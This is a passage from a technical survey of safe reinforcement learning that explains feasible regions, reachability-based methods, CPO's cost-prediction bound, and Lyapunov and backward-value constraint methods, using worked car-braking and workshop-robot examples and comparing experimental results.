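Canary was the safest method in every task, although CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe seeds in the hazard task. Canary's reward in that task was 4.0, compared with 6.4 for CVaR-CPO and 69.0 for PPO. On the ice, its reward was 0.67, compared with 0.93 for CVaR-CPO.

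In the battery and hazard tasks, the policies from every seed ended up violating the Cantelli constraint. They mostly kept to the 2% limit anyway, because the inequality is so conservative that a policy can violate the constraint and still be safe. This margin is useful in practice, but the guarantee that satisfying the Cantelli constraint also satisfies the chance constraint did not apply to those policies.

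For the same policies, assuming a normal distribution can badly underestimate the violation rate. In the battery task, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, which under a normal distribution implies a violation rate of about one in a billion. The actual rate was about two million times higher.

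## The states from which a policy stays safe

The planner for anytime constraints had to avoid dead ends, states in which every action costs more than the remaining budget. Physical systems have dead ends too. A car doing 50 km/h two metres from a wall has not hit it yet, but it can no longer brake in time. A learner must obey a rule such as "never hit the wall" at every step, and whether it still can depends on the current state and on what its policy does next.

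To write such a rule as a state constraint, the designer chooses a function h(s) that is at most zero in acceptable states and requires h(s) ≤ 0 at every step. Budgets also fit this form. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the state records the remaining budget η, setting h = −η turns "never overspend" into a state constraint.

### Three sets of states

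The safe set contains every state with h(s) ≤ 0. The feasible region of a policy π contains the states from which following π never breaks the constraint. The maximum feasible region contains the states from which at least one policy never breaks it. Every policy's feasible region lies inside the maximum feasible region, which lies inside the safe set.

Suppose the state of a car is its distance from a wall and its speed, written (distance, speed). At each step the car can brake, which lowers its speed by 1, or hold its speed. The distance then falls by the new speed. Distance 0 is a violation, and a car that hits the wall stays there.

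From (3, 2), a policy that always brakes goes to (2, 1) and then stops at (2, 0). A late-braking policy brakes only when the distance is less than 3 and otherwise holds its speed. From (3, 2), this policy holds its speed and reaches (1, 2), then brakes but still hits the wall at (0, 1).

A car braking fully from speed v travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops. A state is therefore in the maximum feasible region exactly when its distance is greater than v(v − 1)/2.

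| Speed | Distances in the safe set | Maximum feasible region | Feasible region of late braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| 2 | 1 or more | 2 or more | 2, 4, 6, … |
| 3 | 1 or more | 4 or more | none |

The late-braking policy's safe region has holes. At speed 2 the car covers two units per step. From an even distance it reaches distance 2 and brakes just in time, but from an odd distance it goes from 3 to 1, where braking is too late.

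### From a fixed cost to a rule about actions

A state constraint, when applied to a whole policy, is a fixed-cost constraint with a limit of zero, like the earlier rule against driving fast in the workshop. A policy meets it if every possible starting state is in the policy's feasible region. If the car always starts at (4, 2), the late-braking policy meets the constraint, even though the car would crash if it started at (3, 2).

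As with the workshop door, the constraint comes to depend on the policy when the learner turns the requirement into a rule about single actions. Holding speed at (5, 2) leads to (3, 2), which is safe if the policy brakes from there, but the late-braking policy crashes.

The rule does not depend on the policy if it permits every action that leads to a state in the maximum feasible region. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines its "optimal feasible action set" in terms of the best achievable safety value, which is equivalent when the dynamics are deterministic. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls finding the maximum feasible region the main challenge. Instead of finding it first, a learner can start from the feasible region of its current policy and try to enlarge it.

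If a run may start outside the maximum feasible region, no policy can satisfy the zero limit. Most of the methods below therefore aim for a policy that earns reward while staying safe inside the region and causes as little harm as possible outside it.

### Why a one-step check can fail

A simple controller might check only that its next state is acceptable. From (3, 2), holding passes this check because the car ends up at distance 1. But the car is then at (1, 2), where neither action passes.

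The tutorial *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) distinguishes two properties of a state. A state is initially feasible if some policy passes the algorithm's check there. It is endlessly feasible if the algorithm will always find a passing policy at the next state, whichever passing policy it chooses at each step. In this example, the state (3, 2) is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible under the one-step check. The definition covers every passing policy because the algorithm chooses among them by reward, and the one with the highest reward may lead to a state where no policy passes.

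The tutorial proves that weakening a check never enlarges the endlessly feasible region and may shrink it, provided the original check is no stricter than the real constraint imposed for all time. A weaker check accepts more states at the current step, but it also accepts actions that lead to dead ends. With the one-step check, the endlessly feasible states at speed 2 are those with even distances. If the controller looks two steps ahead, it rejects holding at (3, 2), and every distance from 2 upwards becomes endlessly feasible. At speed 3, it has to look three steps ahead.

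A check can also be too strict. The tutorial's example uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. With one setting of its parameter, the check rejects states from which the car could have stopped.

The ideal check looks one step ahead and tests whether the next state lies in the maximum feasible region. With this check, initial and endless feasibility are the same, but a
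partly trained policy may still fail it. In the tutorial's braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps passed the check at first, failed it one time step later and eventually broke the real constraint. After 10,000 training steps, the policy stayed within the limit throughout the run shown.

### Functions that mark the region

To use a feasible region in an algorithm, we must compute it without simulating every run forever. A feasibility function F assigns each state a number that is at most zero exactly when the state is in the policy's feasible region. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also requires F to satisfy a recursion that links each state to the next one. The recursion must preserve order, so that larger inputs never give smaller outputs, and each application must shrink the largest difference between any two candidate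 functions to at most γ times its previous size. Applying the recursion repeatedly to any starting guess then produces functions that converge to F.

Let c(s) be 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and let s′ be the state that follows s under the policy. The table lists three common functions, and its last two columns give their values at (3, 2), with γ = 0.9 and h = 1 − distance.

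| Function | Meaning | Recursion | Always brake | Late braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost value function | discounted number of violating steps | F(s) = c(s) + γF(s′) | 0 | 8.1 |
| Constraint decay function | γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation | F(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γF(s′) | 0 | 0.81 |
| Reachability value | largest h along the run | V(s) = max{h(s), V(s′)} | −1 | 1 |

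Under late braking, the car reaches the wall after two steps and stays there, so the cost value is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.81/0.1 = 8.1. The constraint decay function counts only the first violation, which gives 0.9² = 0.81.

All three functions mark the same region but measure different things. The cost value increases with the length of a violation, the constraint decay function with how soon it happens, and the reachability value with its depth. A negative reachability value also gives the run's smallest safety margin. Without discounting, however, the reachability recursion does not shrink differences between value estimates, so it lacks the convergence property that the other two have.

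### Feasible policy iteration

Ordinary policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy and improving the policy with those values. Feasible policy iteration adds a step that identifies the feasible region, and it uses a different improvement rule on each side of the boundary:

1. Compute the expected total reward of the current policy from each state.
2. Compute the policy's feasibility function, and so its feasible region.
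3. In each state inside the region, consider only actions that lead to another state inside it, and choose the one with the highest immediate reward plus discounted value.
4. In each state outside the region, ignore reward and choose the action whose next state has the lowest feasibility value.

The algorithm repeats these steps with the new policy. The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward among those with the maximum feasible region.

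Suppose the car's reward at each step is the distance it covers, so that it wants to get close to the wall quickly. The first update of the late-braking policy, using the constraint decay function, includes these decisions:

| State | In the region? | Holding leads to | Braking leads to | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | No | (1, 2), F = 0.9 | (2, 1), F = 0 | brake |
| (5, 3) | No | (2, 3), F = 0.9 | (3, 2), F = 0.81 | brake |
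| (2, 2) | Yes | the wall | (1, 1), F = 0 | brake |
| (2, 1) | Yes | (1, 1), total reward 1 | (2, 0), total reward 0 | hold |

At (5, 3), both options lead to a crash under the old policy, and braking only delays it. But the same update also makes the car brake at (3, 2), so (5, 3) becomes safe too. For speeds up to 3, one update is enough to reach the maximum feasible region.

The second update can then increase the reward. The first update made the policy brake at (5, 2) because holding led to (3, 2), from which the old policy crashed. Because the policy has changed, (3, 2) is now inside the region and holding is permitted. Holding gives a total reward of 2 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 3.71, compared with 1 + 0.9 × 2.71 = 3.44 for braking.

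### Why the region only grows

From any state in the old policy's region, the new policy in step 3 chooses an action that leads to another state in that region, so a run that starts there never leaves. Every state in the region satisfies h(s) ≤ 0, so the new policy is safe from all of them. The new region therefore contains the old one.

For states outside the region, the proof applies the new policy's recursion repeatedly, starting from the old policy's feasibility function, F. The first application gives a function no higher than F in any state, because the new policy chooses next states with the lowest F. The recursion preserves order, so each later application gives a function no higher than the one before. These functions converge to the new policy's feasibility function, which is therefore at most F in every state.

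Yang and colleagues also bound how fast the algorithm converges. After k updates, the largest gap between the policy's feasibility function and the best possible one is at most γᵏ times the initial gap. With the constraint decay function, this means that if the policy still crashes after N steps from a state where a crash is avoidable, then γᴺ ≤ γᵏ, so N is at least k. Each update therefore raises the minimum delay before any avoidable crash by one step. In a finite deterministic process, a run that stays safe for as many steps as there are states will stay safe forever, so the algorithm needs at most about that number of updates to find the maximum feasible region.

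Reward improves at the same rate. Within the first policy's feasible region, each update multiplies the shortfall from the best policy that stays inside that region by at most γ. Methods based on multipliers do not guarantee this for their intermediate policies.

These proofs assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics, deterministic policies and exact calculation of both functions, so in effect they cover planning with known dynamics.

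### Replacing the table with a neural network

For continuous problems, Yang and colleagues combine the method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. A neural network estimates the constraint decay function at the state each action leads to. This network is a kind of safety critic, a learned estimate of an action's future risk. Since a network rarely outputs exactly zero, they count an action as feasible when the estimate is below 0.1.

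With γ = 0.99, the function falls below 0.1 when the first violation is 230 or more steps away. The network can therefore label a state feasible even if the policy is certain to fail after 230 steps. Yang and colleagues note that the threshold is valid where a policy that avoids violations for a limited time will avoid them for ever, as with a car that comes to a stop. SAC uses random policies, so the function is an average over runs. A state from which 9% of runs crash almost at once and the rest never crash also has a value below 0.1.

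The experiments compared the method on four control tasks with baselines including CPO, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, and SAC with a hand-designed barrier function. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation and, in brackets, the normalised return. A return of 0 matches that of a near-optimal controller that knows the dynamics and respects the constraint.

| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
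|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 (−0.01) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.10) | 0 (−0.03) |
| SAC with multiplier | 0 (−0.20) | 0 (−0.22) | 0 (−0.59) | 8.9 (−5.81) |
| CPO | 4.2 (0.17) | 100 (−17.56) | 0 (−0.04) | 0 (−0.06) |
| SAC with barrier | 4.2 (−0.07) | 0 (−3.84) | 8.7 (−1.34) | 31.1 (−28.43) |

Feasible policy iteration was the only method with no violations in all four tasks, though in each task at least one other method also had none. The percentages are consistent with 15 to 24 starting states per task and three random seeds, so "zero" means no violations in roughly 45 to 72 runs. In four harder robot navigation tasks, its violations were near zero but not zero.

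In four grid worlds small enough for tables to replace the networks, feasible policy iteration settled quickly, while Q-learning with a multiplier oscillated. Feasible policy iteration drops an action as soon as it estimates that the action is infeasible, even if the penalty does not yet outweigh the reward.

### A separate multiplier for each state

Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), the method of Yu and colleagues, keeps the Lagrangian but changes what it penalises. Its constraint is V(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s in the maximum feasible region, where V is the reachability value of the policy. Since there is one constraint per state, there is also one multiplier per state, and a neural network λ(s) represents them all. The policy minimises the average over starting states of

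−(expected total reward from s) + λ(s) V(s),

while the multipliers rise wherever V(s) is positive.

The learner does not need to know the maximum feasible region in advance. If a starting state is outside it, no policy can reduce V(s) to zero, so the multiplier λ(s) keeps rising until it reaches a preset cap. If the cap is large enough, reward hardly matters from that state and the policy minimises the worst violation instead. If the starting state is inside the region, λ(s) can settle at a finite value. When the starting states cover the whole maximum feasible region, every policy that satisfies the constraints has that region as its feasible region.

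Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in finite problems if the value estimates learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest of all. To make the reachability value converge as well, they use a discounted recursion:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}.

Discounting changes which states the function marks as safe. With γ = 0.9, the late-braking policy has a discounted value of 0.61 at (3, 2) and 0.15 at (5, 2), which correctly mark both states as unsafe. At (7, 2) the value is −0.47, which wrongly marks the state as safe, since the car hits the wall four steps later. The current distance contributes a large negative term that outweighs the later crash. Raising γ to 0.99 corrects this case but not (21, 2), where the crash is eleven steps away. The discounted value is never above the undiscounted one, so discounting can make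 an unsafe state look safe but never the reverse. The error goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

In experiments on a double integrator, a simple system in which the learner controls the acceleration of a point, the learned region closely matched the numerical solution. In another task, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted altitudes of 0.5 to 1.5. RCRL learned a policy that tracked the permitted part of the circle accurately with no violations. A version with a barrier function also avoided violations, but only by flying horizontally, because it classified almost any vertical speed as unsafe.

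Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL aims for safety only after training converges. It also causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible region rather than staying well inside it.

### Getting back to safety

Minimising the worst violation does not reliably bring a policy into the feasible region when it is already outside. Suppose a robot is standing in water 3 units deep. It can walk out, or it can move to a spot 2 units deep and stay there forever. The reachability value is 3 either way because the maximum includes the current state, so RCRL's objective does not favour leaving the water.

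In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) raise this objection and propose a method, RESPO, that minimises the discounted sum of violations instead. With γ = 0.9, this sum is 3 for walking out and 3 + 18 = 21 for staying. For deterministic dynamics, they prove that the optimal policy returns to the feasible region whenever it can, provided γ is close enough to 1.

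The condition on γ matters when the robot must pass through a worse state to leave a bad one. Suppose it is standing in water 1 unit deep and must cross a spot 5 units deep to get out. At γ = 0.5, the discounted cost is 2 for staying and 3.5 for leaving, so the optimal policy stays in the water. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for staying and 5.5 for leaving, so the optimal policy leaves.

Ganai and colleagues also argue that the worst violation is a weak training signal. If the policy improves part of a run without changing its worst moment, the reachability value of every state before that moment stays the same, while the sum of violations falls.

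### When the dynamics are random

If a state is feasible only when safety from it is certain, random dynamics may leave the feasible region almost empty. Suppose the car's brakes fail with probability 1% at each step, independently. From (10, 1), the car hits the wall if the brakes fail ten times in a row, which has probability 10⁻²⁰. Only a car that has already stopped is certain to stay safe, so (3, 2) and (1, 2) would both be infeasible, although the probability of a crash under full braking is about 1% from (3, 2) and 100% from (1, 2).

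RESPO therefore uses φ*(s), the probability that the safest policy ever breaks the constraint from s. For any fixed policy, the probability of ever breaking the constraint is 1 in a violating state and otherwise equals its average over the next states. The objective weights reward by 1 − φ* and the sum of violations by φ*. At (3, 2), the policy mostly maximizes reward subject to the constraint, while at (1, 2) it only tries to keep violations low.

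Since φ* is unknown, RESPO trains a network p(s) to output 1 in a violating state and γ times its output at the next state otherwise. With deterministic dynamics, p(s) is exactly the constraint decay function. With random dynamics, it is the average of γᴺ over runs, which mixes how likely a violation is with how soon it happens. At γ = 0.99, a certain crash 100 steps ahead and a 37% chance of an immediate crash both score about 0.37.

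p estimates the risk of the safest policy only if the learning rates are in the right order. If p's learning rate is too high, p follows the failures of the current policy, which may be avoidable. If it is too low, the multiplier may grow very large while p is still being learned. In the experiments, raising or lowering p's learning rate reduced the reward.

The convergence theorem guarantees only a locally optimal policy for the weighted objective, and its feasibility assumption covers only starting states where φ* is zero. With unreliable brakes, no moving car starts in such a state, so the theorem gives no guarantee about how often the final policy crashes.

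In tests on simulated robots, RESPO usually earned the highest reward among the safe methods, with few violations. On a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RCRL because its theory covers only deterministic problems, but those are rare in practice. When Ganai and colleagues put the reachability value back into their method, cumulative cost rose sharply. A standard multiplier method with a cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

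### Reducing risk with every update

RCRL and RESPO both depend on multipliers, which can take a long time to settle. The cone-constrained method of Hao and colleagues instead looks for policy updates that increase reward and reduce risk at the same time, with no multiplier to learn.

Their measure of risk generalises the constraint decay function. Each state has an unsafety score u(s), which is 0 in safe states and approaches 1 as the violation grows, and the risk function satisfies

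F(s) = u(s) + γ (1 − u(s)) E[F(s′)].

If u can only be 0 or 1, F is the original constraint decay function. The graded score matters once violations occur, because the original function is 1 in every violating state and so can't distinguish a wheel on the lane marking from a car in the oncoming lane. In both versions, F is zero only where the policy is certain to stay safe.

At each update, the method estimates which change to the policy's parameters would increase reward and which would reduce risk. If these two directions conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then takes a weighted sum of what remains. For example, if the reward direction is (3, 0) and the risk-reducing direction is (−0.6, 0.8), their plain sum is (2.4, 0.8), which points against the second direction and would increase risk. After the projection, the directions are (1.92, 1.44) and (0, 0.8). Each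 is weighted in proportion to the length of the other, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The resulting update is (0.48, 0.96), which improves both objectives.

Hao and colleagues prove that such an update increases reward and reduces risk if the step is small enough, unless the reward-increasing and risk-reducing directions are exactly opposite. When the directions are nearly opposite, the algorithm follows only the risk-reducing one. The proof assumes exact gradients, but the algorithm estimates them from samples.

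"Risk" here means the average of F over starting states. An update can lower this average while making some states less safe, so a state may drop out of the feasible region. Feasible policy iteration prevents this because its guarantee holds for each state individually. The cone-constrained method drops this guarantee to get an update rule that suits neural networks.

In an emergency-braking task, the method avoided collisions from all 15 starting states, and its cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also avoided collisions, but its cost was 39.44% above the optimum. Three other methods failed from at least one starting state. For four simulated robots navigating around hazards, the table gives the percentage of episodes with violations late in training, with the return in brackets. Feasible region iteration is a forerunner of feasible policy iteration, and PCRPO is another method that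 projects conflicting gradients.

| Method | Point | Car | Doggo | Racecar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone-constrained | 4.9 (23.7) | 0.5 (28.6) | 0.3 (25.1) | 4.5 (13.9) |
| Feasible region iteration | 4.8 (18.1) | 6.6 (30.7) | 8.3 (10.1) | 83.6 (25.9) |
| PCRPO | 42.8 (22.0) | 11.9 (24.9) | 16.8 (8.8) | 6.6 (15.2) |
| CPO | 50.2 (22.4) | 46.9 (12.7) | 4.8 (25.7) | 26.1 (17.7) |

These are large improvements over CPO. But in two of the four tasks, nearly one episode in twenty still contained a violation, so in those episodes the robot started outside its policy's feasible region. Hao and colleagues did not test RCRL, RESPO or feasible policy iteration, so the ranking of these methods remains open.

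### Errors in a learned region

A mistake in a learned feasibility function can spread to other states. Suppose the network gives (1, 2) a value of 0.05 instead of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner treats the state as feasible. The recursion then gives (3, 2) a value of about 0.045 if the policy holds its speed there, so that state also looks feasible, as does every state from which the car reaches it by holding its speed. The improvement step makes the mistake more dangerous because it chooses the most rewarding action that seems safe, and driving fast towards the wall is rewarding. The opposite mistake, marking a safe state as infeasible, reduces reward but causes no crash.

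The proof that the region only grows does not hold under such errors, because it requires every state in the region to be safe. Collecting more data may not help, because a policy that avoids the boundary generates few examples near it. In Hao and colleagues' braking experiment, the largest errors in the learned boundary were in parts of the state space that the learner had rarely explored.

One response is to verify the network after training, as in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024). This means proving that the learned function satisfies the required conditions throughout a region, not only at sampled states. The 2026 tutorial by Yang and colleagues says that such methods often scale poorly to large problems, and it calls learning the maximum feasible region with formal guarantees an open problem. Barrier functions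 don't avoid the difficulty, because the designer must first supply a good description of the region.

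## Limits recomputed at every policy update

Given the transition probabilities, a planner can check whether any policy satisfies a fixed-cost constraint before running it. Without them, a learner has to predict a new policy's cost from runs of policies it has already tried. This prediction depends on the current policy, so the learner has to repeat it after every update. Even a constraint with a fixed cost function and limit therefore becomes policy-dependent inside a learning algorithm, because the check the learner can carry out changes with its policy.

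### Predicting the cost of a new policy

Suppose a robot at a workshop door enters with probability e and otherwise goes around the workshop. Inside, it drives fast with probability f, which incurs a cost of 1. Nothing else has a cost, so the expected cost is ef. The current policy has e = f = 0.1, so its expected cost is 0.01, below the limit of 0.1.

The cost advantage A(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the expected cost of following the policy from s onward. A positive advantage is bad because it means the action raises the expected cost. Inside the workshop, driving fast has an advantage of 0.9 and driving slowly has an advantage of −0.1.

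The performance-difference identity, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002, gives the exact change in cost from the current policy π to a new policy π′:

C(π′) − C(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ x′(s, a) A(s, a),

where x′ is the occupancy measure of the new policy and A is the advantage under the old one. To see why it holds, write V(s) for the old policy's expected cost from s. The average advantage of an action is its cost plus γ times the average V of the next state, minus V(s). When we add these up along a run of the new policy, with discounting, every V except the one for the starting state cancels. What remains is the new policy's cost minus the old policy's cost.

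The learner can estimate A from its current runs, but x′ describes where a policy that it has never followed would spend its time. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace the new policy's share of time in each state with the old policy's share, x(s), and keep the new action probabilities:

predicted C(π′) = C(π) + (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ x(s) π′(a | s) A(s, a).

For the workshop, this prediction is ef + (e′ − e)f + e(f′ − f). It omits the product (e′ − e)(f′ − f) because the old data cannot show that a robot that enters more often has more opportunities to drive fast.

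| New policy | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| enters 20%, drives fast 20% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| enters 30%, drives fast 30% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| enters 50%, drives fast 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The last policy passes the check even though its cost is two and a half times the permitted amount. Doubling the size of a policy update quadruples the prediction error, so the prediction is reliable only for small updates.

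### The CPO update

CPO, the algorithm that several of the experiments above used as a baseline, therefore limits the size of each update. From the current policy it moves to the policy that maximises the predicted reward, subject to two conditions:

- the predicted cost is at most d
- the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities, averaged over the states that the old policy visits, is at most δ.

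With δ = 0.01, one update can raise the robot's probability of entering from 10% to about 15%, or its probability of driving fast from 10% to about 27%. The second change can be larger because the robot is seldom inside, so that state has little weight in the average. A limit on average divergence is weakest in the states that the old policy rarely visited, where the learner also has the least data.

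When the policy is a neural network, CPO approximates the objective and the cost with linear functions and the KL divergence with a quadratic. It solves the resulting small optimization problem, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the conditions. Zhang and colleagues later replaced the quadratic approximation with a first-order method that needs less computation and has an approximate version of CPO's worst-case bound.

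### What the violation bound is worth

The error in the predicted cost comes entirely from using x(s) in place of x′(s). Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The error is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total difference between x and x′, summed over states. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities, since one departure can affect every later step. A standard inequality bounds this average distance by √(δ/2). Multiplying the three factors gives Achiam and colleagues' guarantee:

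C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the last term is about 140. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy.

The bound is more useful for short horizons. With γ = 0.9 and the same δ and ε, it permits an excess of about 1.3 when the largest possible total is 10. The designer can bring the possible excess toward zero by reducing δ. In practice the excess should fall faster than √δ, because ε usually shrinks too as the new policy approaches the old one. The errors do not add up over a training run, because CPO measures the current cost again before each update. The bound therefore applies to every policy separately, as long as each update has a solution.

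Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is guaranteed to stay within the limit, by adding the worst-case error to the predicted cost. Suppose the current policy is 1 unit below the limit and the update leaves its predicted cost unchanged. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted KL divergence is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 20,000 times smaller than 0.01. Such steps are too small to be practical, so CPO leaves out the worst-case error and relies on δ instead.

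The bound is uninformative for long-run average costs. Converting a discounted total to an average multiplies it by 1 − γ, which leaves one factor of 1 − γ in the denominator. As the horizon grows, this factor goes to zero, so the bound grows without limit. *ACPO* (2023) replaces the bound with one based on how quickly the starting state stops affecting the process.

### Comparison with Lagrangian training

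Lagrangian training oscillates around the limit, as it did for the one-decision robot, because the multiplier reacts only after a violation. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) calls this a lag, and *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that the method does not bound violations before convergence.

CPO also uses a multiplier, but calculates it from scratch at every update as part of solving the small problem.

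Achiam and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated robots. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a zone narrower than the circle. With a four-legged robot, Lagrangian training kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then spiked because the multiplier was too small to offset the extra reward that running earned from violations. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the tasks with a simple point robot, but could greatly reduce reward. Fixed penalties were no easier to set. With the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to massive violations, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward.

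CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all the tasks. In most of them, though, the learning curves plot a stricter cost, which includes the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Without this addition, CPO slightly exceeded the true limit.

### Haviv's objection

A learner can split the limit on total cost into limits at individual states and check each choice against the limit at its state, instead of predicting the total cost of a new policy. But an example by Moshe Haviv shows that it cannot simply give every state the original limit.

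Bellman's principle of optimality requires that, whatever the first decision, the remaining decisions are the best ones from the state it led to. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), a problem with limits on expected frequencies can have a unique optimal policy that breaks this principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) reproduces Haviv's example, in which the learner makes only one choice, in a state y. If it picks action b there, it spends 10% of its time in bad states. A run that starts earlier reaches y half the time and otherwise enters a branch where the learner spends 20% of its time in bad states. With action b, the average share of time in bad states is then 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15.

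Suppose the limit is 0.12. A run that starts in y is allowed to use action b, but a run that reaches y from an earlier state is not. In the second case, the learner has to give up b because of a branch it can no longer reach.

Haviv points out that a limit on the frequencies within each run avoids this. In the example, however, no policy could guarantee such a limit from the earlier state, since every run on the other branch breaks it. The 2011 paper argues in response that the policy in y is still optimal under a modified limit, which here is 0.04 because 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.04) = 0.12. This is useful for the algorithms because it shows that each state needs its own limit.

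### The Lyapunov method

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate such limits from a baseline policy that is already safe. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that a stable system gradually loses. Here it is a number L(s) ≥ 0 for each state, which serves as an allowance for the expected cost from that state on. It must satisfy two conditions. The allowance at the starting state is at most d, and in every state

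L(s) ≥ expected cost of the next step + expected L of the next state,

where both expectations are for the baseline policy. At the end of a run, L is zero.

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state is also safe. Applying the inequality repeatedly from the starting state shows that L(s₀) is at least the policy's expected cost up to any later step, and so at least its total cost. The learner can therefore check each state separately, without predicting how often the new policy will visit each one.

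One possible L is the baseline's expected cost from each state, but this leaves no room for extra cost. Chow and colleagues therefore distribute the slack, d − C(π), over the states as an added cost. In the simplest version, the added cost is the same at every step and equals the slack divided by the expected length of a run.

In the workshop example, the slack is 0.09 and the robot makes 1.1 decisions per run on average, so the charge is about 0.082. This gives L = 0.1 + 0.082 = 0.182 inside the workshop and L = 0.1 at the door. The new policy may drive fast with probability at most 0.182, and may enter with probability at most 0.1/0.182 = 0.55. If both probabilities are at their maximum, the policy's cost is exactly 0.1. CPO's cost check, without the KL limit, would have accepted a policy with a cost of 0.25.

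The learner then takes the new policy as its baseline, recomputes L and repeats the update. Chow and colleagues prove that, when the transition probabilities are known, every policy in this sequence meets the limit and none has a lower return than the one before. The guarantee holds for updates of any size, provided the first policy is safe.

The sequence can stop well short of the best policy. Suppose entering the workshop has a reward of 1 and driving fast inside adds 0.5. The best safe policy always enters and drives fast 10% of the time, for a reward of 1.05. After the update above, the robot enters 55% of the time, for a reward of 0.60. Its cost is now at the limit, so no slack is left to distribute and L permits no further improvement. To enter more often, the robot would first have to drive more slowly inside, and an update that increases reward in each state will not make that change.

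The result depends on how the slack is divided. The paper's main version chooses the charges by a linear program that maximises their sum, which puts the entire slack on the state that the baseline visits least, in this example the workshop. The robot may then always drive fast inside but may enter only 10% of the time, and it stops with a reward of 0.15.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that these algorithms are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy. They prove that a suitable L permits an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to that policy, but checking this requires estimating its distance from a policy that is still unknown.

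The experiments used a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles, where a robot was allowed to hit at most five obstacles on average on its way to the goal. With known transition probabilities, the method's policies stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and earned high rewards. The Lagrangian method came close to the optimum in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became more common. Two older methods that replace the limit with a stricter one were always safe but hardly improved on the baseline.

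In the learning experiments, the robot started from a random policy, so the safety guarantee did not apply at first. Once the Lyapunov algorithms had found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe. These algorithms choose from a finite list of actions, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* notes that extending them to continuous actions is not straightforward.

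### Backward value functions

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, also turn the limit on the total into limits at each state, but they look at the cost already incurred. An ordinary value function estimates the expected cost from a state onwards. A backward value function estimates the expected cost of getting there, given that the policy is now in that state. The learner can train both on the same runs. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

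expected cost so far + expected cost from now on ≤ d,

counting the cost of the current state only once.

Earlier methods added the remaining budget, η, to the state, which tracks what the current run has spent. The backward value function instead gives the average amount spent over all the ways of reaching the state. This keeps the state space small, but the average changes whenever the policy does, so the learner has to re-estimate it after each update.

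In the workshop example, the cost so far is zero both at the door and inside. The robot may drive fast with probability at most 0.1, and may enter every time, because the current policy's cost inside is 0.1. A single update therefore reaches the best policy, which the Lyapunov method missed. However, the rule excludes some safe policies. Entering 10% of the time and then always driving fast meets the limit on average, but the expected cost once inside is 1. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are generally stricter than the original and that the final policy may be suboptimal.

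The larger difference between the two methods is how they divide the slack. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms, currently drives slowly in both, and has a limit of 0.1 on its expected cost. With backward value functions, the check for each room holds behaviour in the other room fixed. Each check permits fast driving with probability 0.1, so the total expected cost can reach 0.2. The Lyapunov method would allow each room 0.05, which keeps the total at 0.1.

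Satija and colleagues therefore require small updates. If T is the length of a run and c_max the largest cost of a step, the action probabilities in any state may change by at most

(d − C(π)) / (2 c_max T²)

in total variation distance, which for two actions is the change in the probability of either one. The paper's own grid world has a limit of 20, a cost of 10 for each pit and runs of up to 200 steps. Even a policy with no cost at all could then shift only 0.0025% of its probability per update, and would need at least 40,000 updates to switch from one action to another. As the policy approaches the limit, the permitted change shrinks to zero.

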